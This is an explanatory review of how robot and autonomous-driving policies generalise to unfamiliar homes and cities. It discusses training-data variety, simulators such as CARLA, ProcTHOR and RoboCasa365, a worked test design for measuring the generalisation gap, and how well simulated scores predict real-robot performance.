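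One reason may be that the models had learned from real images but were tested in simulated ones. Another may be that they had only imitated good driving and had little practice at recovering from drift, the problem that DAgger addresses. Whatever the reason, better open-loop scores did not bring better driving. Lin and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with their robot arm. One version of the pouring policy matched recorded movements more closely than another but scored 0.72 in real trials, while the other scored 0.90.

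Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result from far more data. The study used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers in cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Performance improved as a power law in the computing used for training, and closed-loop results improved too. But the models received the positions of roads and vehicles instead of camera images, so they never had to interpret an unfamiliar-looking street. The study also didn't measure the effect of adding cities.

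The training method can matter more than the amount of data. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model trained by imitation improved little in closed-loop simulation after about 20,000 recorded scenes. A model trained by reinforcement learning collided and left the road much less often, and it made more progress towards its goal once it had practised on 1,000 scenes. Like the self-play policies that practised on Singapore's map, it had to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

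There is less evidence on adding whole cities. In the Pittsburgh experiment by Poh and colleagues, adding the city to the training data raised scores by about 11 points there and by less than one point elsewhere. Even a model without cameras gained 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so not all of the local gain came from memorising streets.

The small gain elsewhere could reflect a slow general improvement. If each doubling of cities removes 15 per cent of failures, going from three cities to four, which is less than half a doubling, would remove 6 or 7 per cent. For a model that already scores 88 out of 100, that is also less than one point. Distinguishing a slow general improvement from none would take many more cities.

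### New rooms or new objects

The number of places is a rough measure of variety, because a new place can differ in its wallpaper, layout or contents. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, separated scenes from objects. They had π0.5 practise picking things up in simulated homes. A second network, called a critic, learned to predict which movements would lead to success, and training shifted π0.5 towards those movements.

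In one series of runs, the researchers added training scenes but kept the same object. The robot succeeded more often in new scenes, but even with 16 training scenes it did hardly better with new objects than the original π0.5. In the other series, they added objects, each in a single scene, and the robot succeeded more often both with new objects and in new scenes.

A likely reason is that a new scene in these tests mainly changed the image, while a new object usually needed a different grip. Training in more scenes covered visual changes but few behavioural ones, to use the terms of Gao, Belkhale and colleagues' taxonomy.

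The choice of objects may explain why this seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that more objects in each place added little. Their objects were all bottles or all computer mice, and a robot that can grip one bottle has little to learn to grip another. Korniak and colleagues' objects ranged from ladles to boxes. Developers should therefore count the kinds of object that need different movements rather than individual objects.

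Practice also helped more when the objects were similar, so practising with a spatula helped with a knife more than practising with a box did. In another version of the method, the policy stayed unchanged and the critic picked the best of 32 proposed movements. Success with wine bottles in that version rose from 24 to 44 per cent when the training objects included more similar shapes, such as soap dispensers. When training changed the policy itself, average success over new objects improved, but success with wine bottles was only 12 per cent, well below the original π0.5's.

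Training on more types of object may eventually stop helping. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, used software that draws a box around the target in the camera image, so the policy only has to learn to handle whatever is in the box. Performance levelled off as they added types of object. They recorded up to 16 types for each task but in only four places, which may be part of the reason.

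### Data from where the policy fails

Developers can also choose what to record based on the policy's mistakes. In RoboPocket, a phone shows the path the policy would take through the real scene. If the path looks wrong, the user records a better one with a hand-held gripper, and the policy retrains within minutes. In Fang and colleagues' tests on four tasks, policies trained this way needed as little as half the data to match those trained on ordinary demonstrations.

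They also compared 48 corrections from one scene with 12 from each of four. On a block-sorting task, the single-scene corrections raised the average score in the other three scenes from 0.66 to 0.87, and the four-scene corrections raised it to 0.93. This is consistent with variety helping, but the four-scene set included corrections that users had recorded in those three scenes, so some of its advantage must come from local data.

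The same problem undermines a study of driving data. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained models to predict how traffic will develop and measured their prediction error, called surprise, on recordings from Miami and Austin. One model learned from 63,000 scenarios in a dataset that Jaiswal treats as a single geography. Another learned from the same number of scenarios, drawn from that dataset and a second one. Its surprise was 16.5 per cent lower, at 0.228 compared with 0.273.

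The comparison mostly shows that training on recordings from the test cities helps in those cities, though Jaiswal attributes the difference to geographic diversity. The second dataset covers the test cities, Miami and Austin, and supplied about three-quarters of the mixture. The supposedly single geography also includes Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A model trained only on the second dataset did worse than one trained on the mixture, which would support Jaiswal's explanation, but its training became unstable and Jaiswal ran it only once.

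The surprise score is also hard to interpret because each model predicts its own numerical summary of the traffic, so the errors of two models may not be on the same scale. The models received no camera images and did not drive. A fair test would train one model on data from a single city and another on the same amount of data from several cities, then have both drive in a city that neither had data from.

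### Altered images and random simulations

Developers can also create variety without visiting new places. The cheapest way is image augmentation, in which software alters the training images and usually leaves the recorded action unchanged. Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of the game screen with random colours, and agents trained on 500 levels did better on new levels. Suomela and colleagues varied the colours in their images and mirrored half of them, reversing the steering to match.

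Augmentation works only if the developer knows the right action for the altered image. A darker picture of a cupboard requires the same movement as the original. But if software paints out the handle, the recorded pull is probably wrong, and the recording doesn't show how a person would have opened the door without one. Mirroring a Boston street puts traffic on the left, which might help a car prepare for Singapore, but it also makes the text on all the signs backwards.

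In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary features of a simulator, such as textures, lighting, friction and weight, in the hope that the real world will be like one more variation. Robots can learn how objects behave as well as how they look, because the simulator calculates physical effects such as what happens when a heavier pan starts to slip. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues credited randomised traffic and vehicle handling for their driving policies' success in new cities. But the simulator varies only what its developers have made adjustable, so randomising the wallpaper will not teach a robot about a new kind of drawer handle.

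Simulating realistic physics takes a lot of computing, and visual changes often don't require it. For the training on still scenes described earlier, Yang and colleagues made many of their pictures with a game engine, using 10 scenes with 100 objects in each. Adding real photographs raised success by about a further 7 per cent. The full method did about 18 per cent better than adding pictures from image-generating models. Those models could redraw a scene from a camera angle about 30 degrees away, but failed at more extreme angles. When a robot parks on the other side of a table, its view changes by much more than 30 degrees.

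### Pictures from the web

Pretraining on web images exposes a policy to far more places than any robot has visited. Lin and colleagues' pouring policy started from the pretrained image encoder DINOv2 and scored 0.90. The same network scored 0.03 when it started from random weights and learned only from the robot demonstrations.

Training in 32 places was enough for a network that had already processed a vast number of other scenes, which the count excludes. A developer starting without those scenes would probably need many more places or a smaller network.

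Pretraining alone was not enough either. When Lin and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the rest of the policy, the score was 0.00, because the encoder had to adjust to the robot's own images and movements. Larger encoders also did better. The three sizes tested scored 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90, from smallest to largest.

Web images can show a robot what thousands of kitchens look like, but not how hard to pull a particular drawer. This may be part of why web data helped π0.5 handle unfamiliar types of object but did not significantly improve its performance on full chores.

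## How are simulated homes and cities built and used as tests?

Developers can run a policy in thousands of simulated homes or streets, including some it was not trained on. They build these places by hand, generate them from rules or reconstruct them from recordings of real ones. However, several of the best-known tests use the same houses or towns for training and testing and change only the routes or the positions of objects, so their scores are weak evidence of how a policy will perform in unseen places.

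### Repeating a scene and changing one thing

A simulator can restore a scene exactly after each test, which nobody can do in a real kitchen once a robot has knocked over a glass. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source driving simulator in which a number called a seed fixes where other cars and pedestrians appear and how they behave. A tester can keep the seed and change only the weather. If the car then hits a lorry it avoided before, the weather is the likely cause.

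Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous with a real car, such as having a child run in front of it. When a car in CARLA hits a pedestrian, the simulator removes the pedestrian and adds another elsewhere.

Because the simulator stores the exact position of everything in the scene, testers can often tell why a policy failed. CARLA can supply perfect distances and labels, such as "road" or "pedestrian", alongside the camera image. A car that drives well with those but badly with the camera alone probably has a perception problem. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) saved the simulator's state during a household robot's attempts, so that later experiments could start from the same moment.

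### Places built by hand or from scans

Artists built the first two towns in the CARLA driving simulator by hand. They laid out roads and sidewalks, placed buildings, plants and traffic signs one by one, and marked the spots where cars and pedestrians could appear. One town had 2.9 kilometres of road and the other had 1.4. Hand-building gives designers full control, but it is slow. Eight years later, a comparison of urban simulators listed only 15 CARLA scenes.

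Some simulated homes are scans of real buildings. Someone moves a special camera through a house, and software stitches the images into a three-dimensional model. Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, uses such scans, and its largest collection had 1,000 of them by 2022. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) point out in *ProcTHOR* that someone has to visit each house and clean the data afterwards. Objects in these scans cannot move, so a robot can look for the fridge in a scanned kitchen but cannot open it. This makes the scans suitable for testing navigation but not housework.

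BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 household activities set in simulated houses where objects can move and change. Its simulator, OmniGibson, models doors, cloth, liquids and the changes in food as it cooks. Researchers can therefore test a robot on a whole chore, but each house takes more work to prepare than one with fixed objects, and the collection's 2026 competition uses only seven houses.

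Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 simulated kitchens for *RoboCasa365*. They took 50 homes for sale on the property website Zillow, in and around cities such as Austin, Denver and Boston, and rebuilt each kitchen's floor plan as closely as they could. They then made 50 styles, each with its own appliances, fittings and surfaces, and paired every floor plan with every style.

The 2,500 kitchens are somewhat less varied than their number suggests, because 50 well-chosen ones can include each floor plan and each style once. A policy trained in those 50 would find only new combinations in the other 2,450.

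### Houses built by rule

In procedural generation, people write rules and software uses them to produce as many places as a developer wants. ProcTHOR, the generator that Deitke and colleagues built, makes a house in six steps:

1. It starts from a room plan, which a person has written as a tree. In a four-room house, one branch might hold the bedroom and bathroom, and the other the kitchen and living room. Sixteen such plans cover houses with one to ten rooms.
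2. The software draws a rectangle and cuts pieces from its corners. For a house with n rooms, it normally picks the length of each side at random between 3√n − 1.5 and 3√n + 1.5 metres, so between 4.5 and 7.5 metres for four rooms. It later enlarges the whole floor plan by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, to leave the robot space to move.
3. It divides the floor between the branches, and then divides each branch's share between its rooms. If the bedroom has a weight of 3 and the bathroom a weight of 2, the bedroom gets about 60 per cent of their shared area.
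4. It connects the rooms. Bathrooms usually get a single door. A connection between a kitchen and a living room has a 37.5 per cent chance of being fully open, the same chance of being a frame without a door, and a 25 per cent chance of having a door.
5. It picks the ceiling height, the wall and floor materials and the lighting. Each room has a lamp near the ceiling, and one distant light acts as the sun. The views outside come from photographs taken in Seattle and San Francisco at different times of day.
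6. It adds objects from a library of 1,633, starting with furniture. A fridge goes against a wall, and a dining table can come with its chairs. Pictures and windows follow, and then small things such as cups on the worktop.

Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 houses this way in an hour on one workstation with four graphics processors. But the houses all follow the same rules, so a fridge in the middle of the room, or a bathroom shared by two families with a door on each side, would rarely or never appear, however many houses the software made.

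Testing an agent in more held-out ProcTHOR houses therefore cannot show how it performs in a home that does not follow the rules. To test this, the team had artists design ten houses, called ArchitecTHOR, and used them only for testing. The team also tested in AI2-iTHOR, an older set of single rooms designed by artists, and in Habitat's scans of real homes. The task was to find a named kind of object, such as a bed. Training stopped once the agent succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts in its training houses. The table gives success rates, in per cent, with no further training.

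| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | AI2-iTHOR rooms | Scanned homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 42.0 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 53.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 27.0 | 64.9 | 9.7 |

With 10,000 training houses, the generalisation gap was 15 points in the single rooms, 53 in the artists' houses and 70 in the scanned homes. The rooms and houses differ in size, which affects how hard it is to find a bed. Difficulty alone does not explain the gap in the scanned homes, because in a separate comparison, further training on scanned homes raised success in new scans from 9 to 53 per cent.

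### Streets built from video

Simulated scenes can also be built from recordings of real places, which avoids the need for a generator's rules because people have already arranged the scene. *UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) built simulated streets from 32 three-minute clips of YouTube city-tour videos from 24 countries.

First, a language model lists the kinds of object visible in the frames. Other software estimates the camera's path and the distance to each point. It also outlines every object and merges repeated sightings of the same one. This produces a list of objects with their positions, sizes and directions, and records the extent of the road and sidewalk and the colours of the sky.

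The second stage replaces each object with a three-dimensional model from a library of 102,444. The software looks for the right category, then similar proportions, then a similar appearance. It keeps the five best matches for each object, so each video produces five streets with the same layout but different objects, for a total of 160 streets across all the videos.

Finally, the software lays down the road, raises the sidewalk by 15 centimetres and places the objects. It gives each object a weight and friction, so a robot that bumps into a bin can push it over. It can also add moving pedestrians, cars, scooters and wheelchair users.

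The simulated streets only approximate the originals. In a check against 45 carefully measured street recordings, the software kept the right category for 93 per cent of objects but placed them 1.4 metres off on average. An error of that size can close a gap between a bollard and a wall, or open one where a real robot would get stuck. This hardly matters for testing a robot in general, because the street is still plausible, but a developer who wants to know whether a robot can get down one particular street would need a more exact copy.

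Liu and colleagues then trained a policy in the 160 streets to steer a wheeled robot by camera. They tested it in ten streets made by artists who had no access to the training streets or the object library, and it reached its goal in 41.9 per cent of attempts. A policy trained in 160 streets from a rule-based generator succeeded in 9.1 per cent, but that generator uses only a few templates, so the comparison can't be used to judge procedural generation as a whole. Policies trained in the test streets themselves succeeded in only 26.5 per cent of attempts once the routes changed, less than the first policy, which had trained in many other streets.

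### Scenes from a generative model

A generative world model produces the next sensor readings directly from the previous ones and the car's actions, without a stored three-dimensional scene. Waymo announced one, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It produces both camera images and lidar readings, and builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. An engineer can describe a rare event, such as a tornado, for the model to generate, or take a recorded drive and generate what the sensors would have picked up if the car had steered differently.

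This is useful for testing the failures described earlier, because Waymo could generate hundreds of flooded streets or closed freeway lanes instead of waiting to encounter them. But if the model was trained on few examples of deep water, it may make deep water look like a puddle or let a car pass through it too easily. A driving policy trained on the same company's recordings could misjudge deep water in the same way, and would then pass a test it should fail.

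### Tests for household robots

The original *RoboCasa* (2024) offered 120 kitchens and 100 tasks. Generative models produced some of its objects and surface textures. Its successor, RoboCasa365, has 65 tasks that use a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and 300 that combine several. An attempt succeeds only if the robot completes the task.

RoboCasa365 keeps ten target kitchens separate from its 2,500 training kitchens. The target kitchens have their own floor plans and share no appliances, fittings or textures with the training kitchens, so they are entirely new to a policy trained only on the training set. But the benchmark also supplies 500 demonstrations of each test task in the target kitchens, and a policy trained on these is no longer being tested zero-shot.

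The difference is large. The next table shows the success rates, in per cent, of GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA policy that Nasiriany and colleagues trained both ways.

| Tasks | In training kitchens | In target kitchens, zero-shot | In target kitchens, after demonstrations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 43.0 | 41.9 | 68.5 |
| Several skills, familiar task | 9.6 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Several skills, new task | 4.4 | 0.2 | 42.1 |

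Success differs by only about one percentage point between the first two columns for single skills, but falls from 9.6 per cent to zero for familiar tasks that need several skills. The comparison is rough because the policy in the second column had also trained on computer-generated demonstrations of uneven quality. Still, it suggests that a test of only short tasks could miss much of the effect of a new kitchen.

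Later systems have done much better on the long tasks. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that succeeded in 80 per cent of single-skill attempts. When a language model directed the same policy through 20 tasks that required moving around the kitchen, each with between 2 and 15 steps, it completed 19 of 100 attempts. The compounding of failures across steps could account for a fall of this size, since a task of seven steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would be completed only 21 per cent of the time.

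The team then looked for the first unrecovered mistake in each of the 81 failures. In 43 the robot had fumbled the object or its placement, in 21 it had parked badly or failed to get there, and in 17 it had pursued the wrong step. The simulator's record of where everything was made this diagnosis easier. They left the policy unchanged and added aids for each kind of mistake:

- summaries of demonstration videos, to keep the steps in order
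- a searchable memory of earlier camera images
- a check that the target was within reach, with a correction to the robot's position
- a final adjustment of the gripper.

Success rose to 47 per cent, and to 49 per cent on new random seeds. A new seed changes the starting arrangement but not necessarily the kitchen, so the 49 per cent result is mainly evidence that the team had not tuned the aids to particular runs.

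The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K, uses longer chores. Its 2026 edition had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and supplied 20,000 human demonstrations. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the demonstrations last just under six minutes on average. The robot has 1.5 times the average human time to complete each task.

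Each task ends with a list of conditions, and the main score gives partial credit:

**Q = conditions met ÷ all conditions**

If the robot has to put three bottles in the fridge and close the door, but leaves one bottle on the table, it has met three of the four conditions, so Q is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Where a goal can be reached in more than one way, BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* bases the score on the way the robot came closest to completing. It lists full successes separately.

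Hidden tests decide the final ranking. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's account of the 2025 challenge, reports that these tests changed the positions of the relevant objects and the robot's starting position. They included no new tasks or unseen object categories, and the required actions stayed mostly the same as in the demonstrations. The 2026 edition appears to keep this format, with 20 hidden arrangements per task. This is a useful test of whether a robot can finish a long chore in a house it knows, but it does not measure generalisation to a new home.

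Scores on those chores rose quickly. The 2025 winner had an average Q of 0.260 on 50 tasks. In 2026, a model by He and colleagues came second with 0.615 on 100 tasks and fully completed 41.2 per cent of attempts, despite the shorter time limit. The model predicts future images along with the robot's movements. It also receives an estimate of how much of the chore is done, because a closed fridge can look the same before and after the robot has put the food in.

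Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025, came ninth with 0.446 and 27.3 per cent. They used a learned policy for most tasks but handed 14 to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which controlled the robot through software tools. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.639 on those tasks, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The comparison favours GPT-6 Astra because the team chose the tasks on which it had done better in their own trials.

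Another team used GPT-6 Astra for all 100 tasks and completed 37 per cent, with one attempt at each. He et al. note that this took more than 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation. The approach may be a good way to find out what a robot body can do in principle, but for now it is too slow for housework.

### CARLA's two towns

Driving researchers reserved a whole town for testing from the start. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained policies in Town 1 of the CARLA simulator and tested them in Town 2, which has different buildings and textures. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used the same split.

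Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared three driving systems. The first had separate parts for perception, planning and control. The second learned by imitation from about 14 hours of human driving, and the third by reinforcement learning from about 12 days of simulated driving. On the hardest task, the car had to reach a destination through traffic. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which it arrived in time.

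| System | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

New weather made almost no difference to the imitation policy, but the new town cut its success rate from 83 to 38 per cent. The authors attribute this to training that covered four kinds of weather but only one town. The system with separate parts did better in the new weather because its perception happened to suit the conditions chosen for the test.

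The true effect of the new town was probably larger than 45 points. The average route in Town 2 was less than half as long as in Town 1, which gave the car fewer chances to go wrong. A run could also count as a success after a collision, because the test recorded collisions but let the car continue. The imitation policy hit a pedestrian about once every 6.4 kilometres in Town 1 and once every 1.9 kilometres in Town 2. It strayed into the opposite lane about 30 times as often in Town 2 as in Town 1.

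These are results from 2017, and driving policies have improved greatly since. The division into two towns has aged better than the scores.

### Today's driving tests

The second version of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, still uses separate towns, with training routes in one large town and validation routes in another. A team that trains only in the first can therefore test its policy in an unseen town.

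Bench2Drive's short routes also run in CARLA, but its training recordings come from the same towns as its test routes. It is therefore better suited to testing which situations a policy can handle, such as merging or passing a parked car, than to testing how well the policy copes with new streets.

Both tests penalise collisions, unlike the 2017 success rate. On Bench2Drive, the score for a route is

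**driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty for each offence**

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that completes 90 per cent of its route and hits one vehicle therefore scores 90 × 0.6 = 54. An average of about 80, like that of the planner that RoCA improved, could come from mostly clean routes and a few with very low scores, or from many routes with one offence each, so the average alone does not measure safety.

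nuPlan uses recorded drives from the same four cities as NAVSIM. In its closed-loop test, the policy's decisions move the car through a reconstructed scene, while other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow simple rules for keeping their distance. The policy receives a map and the positions of other road users instead of the camera images that NAVSIM supplies.

The usual versions of both tests include all four cities in training. Researchers can choose to keep training and test streets separate or withhold a whole city, as in the NAVSIM experiments described earlier. A buyer comparing two scores should first check that both tests split the data into training and test sets the same way.

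### A worked test design

Suppose a developer wants to measure the generalisation gap of a robot that does five familiar chores, such as closing a fridge and putting a mug in the sink. The developer has 40 simulated homes, based on the floor plans of 40 real ones.

A developer with 40 simulated homes can test generalisation by training two policies. The developer divides the homes at random into groups A and B, which share no floor plans, furniture, appliances or textures. Policy A trains in group A and policy B in group B, with the same number of demonstrations and the same settings. Both policies then attempt every chore in all 40 homes, so each home is tested with one policy that trained in its group and one that did not. This comparison is needed because one group may be harder than the other. If a single policy trained on 20 homes and the other 20 happened to have narrower kitchens,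 the robot would do worse there even if it generalised perfectly.

Each policy makes ten attempts at each chore in each home, with the mug, the clutter and the robot starting in different places each time. Both policies face the same ten arrangements, none of which appeared in the demonstrations, so a policy cannot succeed by replaying a recording, even in a familiar home. At two minutes each, the 2 × 40 × 5 × 10 = 4,000 attempts would take 133 hours of robot time. In real homes, that is more than five days without a break, plus the time to reset every room. Larchenko and colleagues ran six simulators on one graphics processor at a combined speed faster than real time, so ten such processors could finish the simulated trials overnight.

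Suppose the success rates, in per cent, are these:

| | In group A homes | In group B homes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 62 |
| Policy B | 66 | 70 |

Policy A alone would suggest a gap of 80 − 62 = 18 points, and policy B alone a gap of 70 − 66 = 4. Neither is a fair estimate, because group B's homes are harder. Comparing the two policies in the same homes removes that difference. In group A, the policy that trained there leads by 80 − 66 = 14 points, and in group B by 70 − 62 = 8. The average, 11 points, is the generalisation gap:

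**gap = ½ × [(80 + 70) − (62 + 66)] = 11 points**

Averaging over both groups also cancels out any general advantage that one policy has over the other.

The next step is to find out what causes the gap. *RARA* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies in RoboCasa with new camera positions, backgrounds, distracting objects and versions of the target object. The developer can change the same four factors, one at a time, in the homes where each policy trained. Each test repeats the original attempts with the same seeds. Many policies also use random numbers to choose their movements, so the developer should fix those too. If a new camera height lowers the score by 9 points and new wallpaper lowers it by 1, the developer should prioritise varying camera positions in training over varying wallpaper. Changing all four factors together would then show whether they do more harm in combination.

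A developer can use the same comparison to judge a proposed improvement. Kang and colleagues' training method raised average success by 9.5 points in familiar conditions and 13.6 points in changed ones, across 13 tasks in simulation and on a real robot. The gap between familiar and changed conditions therefore shrank by 4.1 points, and most of the improvement was a general gain in skill. Zheng and colleagues ran 180 attempts per method for each task, all in two kitchens absent from training. Their results show which method works better in those kitchens, but measuring the gap would require matching attempts in the training kitchen.

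The last part of the test should use homes from another source, such as ten houses made by artists who have not seen the original 40. Both policies attempt the same five chores there. If they average 64 per cent in each other's homes but 35 per cent in the artists' houses, the 11-point gap applies only to homes like the original 40. The artists' houses might just be harder, so the developer should also train a third policy on some of them and test it on the rest. If that policy scores 60 per cent where the first two score 35, the artists' houses are manageable and the original 40 lacked something the robot needed to learn.

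## Do simulated scores predict real performance, and how many places must a test cover?

Simulated tests can often separate strong robot policies from weak ones, but they are much worse at predicting how often a policy will succeed on a real robot. Researchers have compared simulated and real results in only a few rooms and laboratories. A developer who wants to know how often a robot will fail in other people's homes still has to test it in far more than three real homes.

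### Right order, wrong success rates

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the two sets of scores. Suppose four policies attempt the same chores in a real kitchen and in three simulators, with these success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Real kitchen | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 76 | 80 |
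| B | 76 | 38 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 76 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Simulator 1 ranks all four policies correctly but halves every success rate. A developer could safely use it to choose policy A, but would expect A to fail more often than it succeeds.

The most common measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. Simulator 1 has an r of 1, because halving every score still gives a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. Simulators 2 and 3 each swap one pair of adjacent policies in the ranking, so both have a rank correlation of 0.8, although Simulator 3's mistake would be far worse for a developer.

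Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which takes the cost into account. For each policy, it finds the worst misranking, measured by the difference in real success between the two policies involved, and then averages over all the policies:

**Simulator 2: (0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.02**

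**Simulator 3: (0 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.18**

A low MMRV means that any policies the simulator ranks in the wrong order are about equally good. Simulator 1 has a perfect MMRV of 0, but its scores differ from the real ones by about 26 points on average. A developer who needs the success rate itself therefore also has to check this average difference.

With few policies, a simulator can also rank them well by luck. Four policies have 24 possible orders, and four of those have a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more with the real ranking, so a random order would reach 0.8 about 17 per cent of the time. *H2RBench* (2026), which compares four methods on each task, pools its results across tasks for this reason.

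### SIMPLER and REALM

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot test set-ups, to test policies trained on real recordings. In the main comparison, six policies picked up a drinks can, moved objects next to each other, and opened and closed drawers. The average r was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056. When the researchers instead used an open-loop test, ranking the policies by how closely they matched recorded movements, r was only 0.308 and the MMRV was 0.375.

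The choice of policies probably made a high correlation easier to achieve. One of the six was a version saved at the very start of training, and almost any simulator would score it below the finished version. Li and colleagues point out that r can change drastically when all the policies are about equally good.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator with more realistic images, several camera views and 15 kinds of change to the task or scene. The researchers compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts, using three vision-language-action models on seven tasks under five of those changes. The real robot stood in a laboratory scene absent from the models' training data. Task progress in simulation correlated strongly with task progress in reality, both overall and under each of the five changes.

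The simulators' own makers ran both of these checks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER, REALM and a third simulated benchmark, VLA-Arena, using five newer policies and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking and the real one.

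| Change to the task | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, blur and contrast | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

REALM's results agreed best with the real robot's on average. REALM ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, which was correct for three of them. The exception was altered lighting and blur, where NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 did best on the real robot. REALM also ranked the changes roughly correctly by how much they harmed performance, with unfamiliar objects the most harmful and visual changes the least.

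SIMPLER's average r was 0.402, compared with 0.924 in its makers' own test. The two tests used different policies and tasks, so the lower figure does not prove the earlier one wrong. But it suggests that developers can't assume a simulator checked on one set of policies will rank the next set correctly.

The new rankings are uncertain too. A random order of five policies would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time. Each policy had only five real attempts per task under each change, so policies of similar ability could easily swap ranks by chance.

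Retraining the policies briefly on data from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation between its simulated scores and real performance from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because the simulator's quirks no longer hurt the policies' performance. But too much retraining can make a policy fit the simulator's fixed movements and hide how well it generalises.

### X2Real and JoyAI-Sim

The robot company X Square Robot tested one policy on eight tasks, both in simulation and in reality. Its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation between simulated and real scores of 0.84 for progress and 0.74 for complete success. On the five easier tasks, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.96 respectively. The other three tasks needed precise movements and lowered the overall correlations. Because the company tested only one policy, these figures measure whether the tasks that are hard for that policy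 in simulation are also hard in reality. They cannot show whether simulated scores would identify the better of two policies.

In *JoyAI-Sim*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to how developers normally use a simulator. They tested versions of a tidying policy, taken from different training runs and stages, both in simulation and on a real robot. The simulated and real scores had an r of 0.89 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78. Two versions that tied at 85 per cent in simulation succeeded 95 and 90 per cent of the time on the real robot. That difference could be chance, because real success rates varied by about 5 points between repeated runs.

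The team also had the simulated robot replay the commands from 100 real attempts at tidying a desk. In about 90 of them, the objects ended up in the same places as in reality. The replayed commands did not depend on the simulated camera images, so this result supports the simulator's physics but not its appearance. The simulator completed 128 attempts an hour on eight graphics processors, compared with 40 on the real set-up.

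These checks cover very few places. REALM's real trials took place in one laboratory scene and X2Real's in one green-screen booth, while JoyAI-Sim reconstructs one study and one living room. None of them tested whether the homes that are hardest for a robot in simulation are also hardest in reality, which a developer with 40 simulated homes would need to know.

### Differences in appearance and physics

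Small errors in appearance can invalidate a simulated test. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3 per cent of attempts after Li and colleagues adjusted them. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the colours. To check whether the policies also differed in this way on a real robot, the researchers wrapped a real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's.

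Making only part of a simulated scene realistic can make its scores less predictive of real performance. On the drawer tasks, SIMPLER's MMRV was 0.087 with no adjustments and rose to 0.142 with a photographic background and a realistic drawer but an unadjusted arm. It fell to 0.050 when all three matched the real scene. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the image confuse the policy, though they tested this with only three policies.

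The simulated arm also has to move like the real one. When its stiffness and damping settings reproduced recorded movements well, the MMRV for picking up the can was 0.031. Two settings that reproduced them less well gave 0.070 and 0.100. Changing the can's weight or the gripper's friction altered success rates by up to 15 per cent but left the ranking mostly unchanged.

X Square Robot's trials show that similar success rates in simulation and reality can come from different behaviour. Its policy put a spoon in a bowl in every real attempt and in 80 per cent of simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon at the first try, while the simulated one typically needed many. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. Retrying had made up for the simulator's errors with the spoon, but a failed try with the glasses could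 fold their legs, and the policy could not recover from that.

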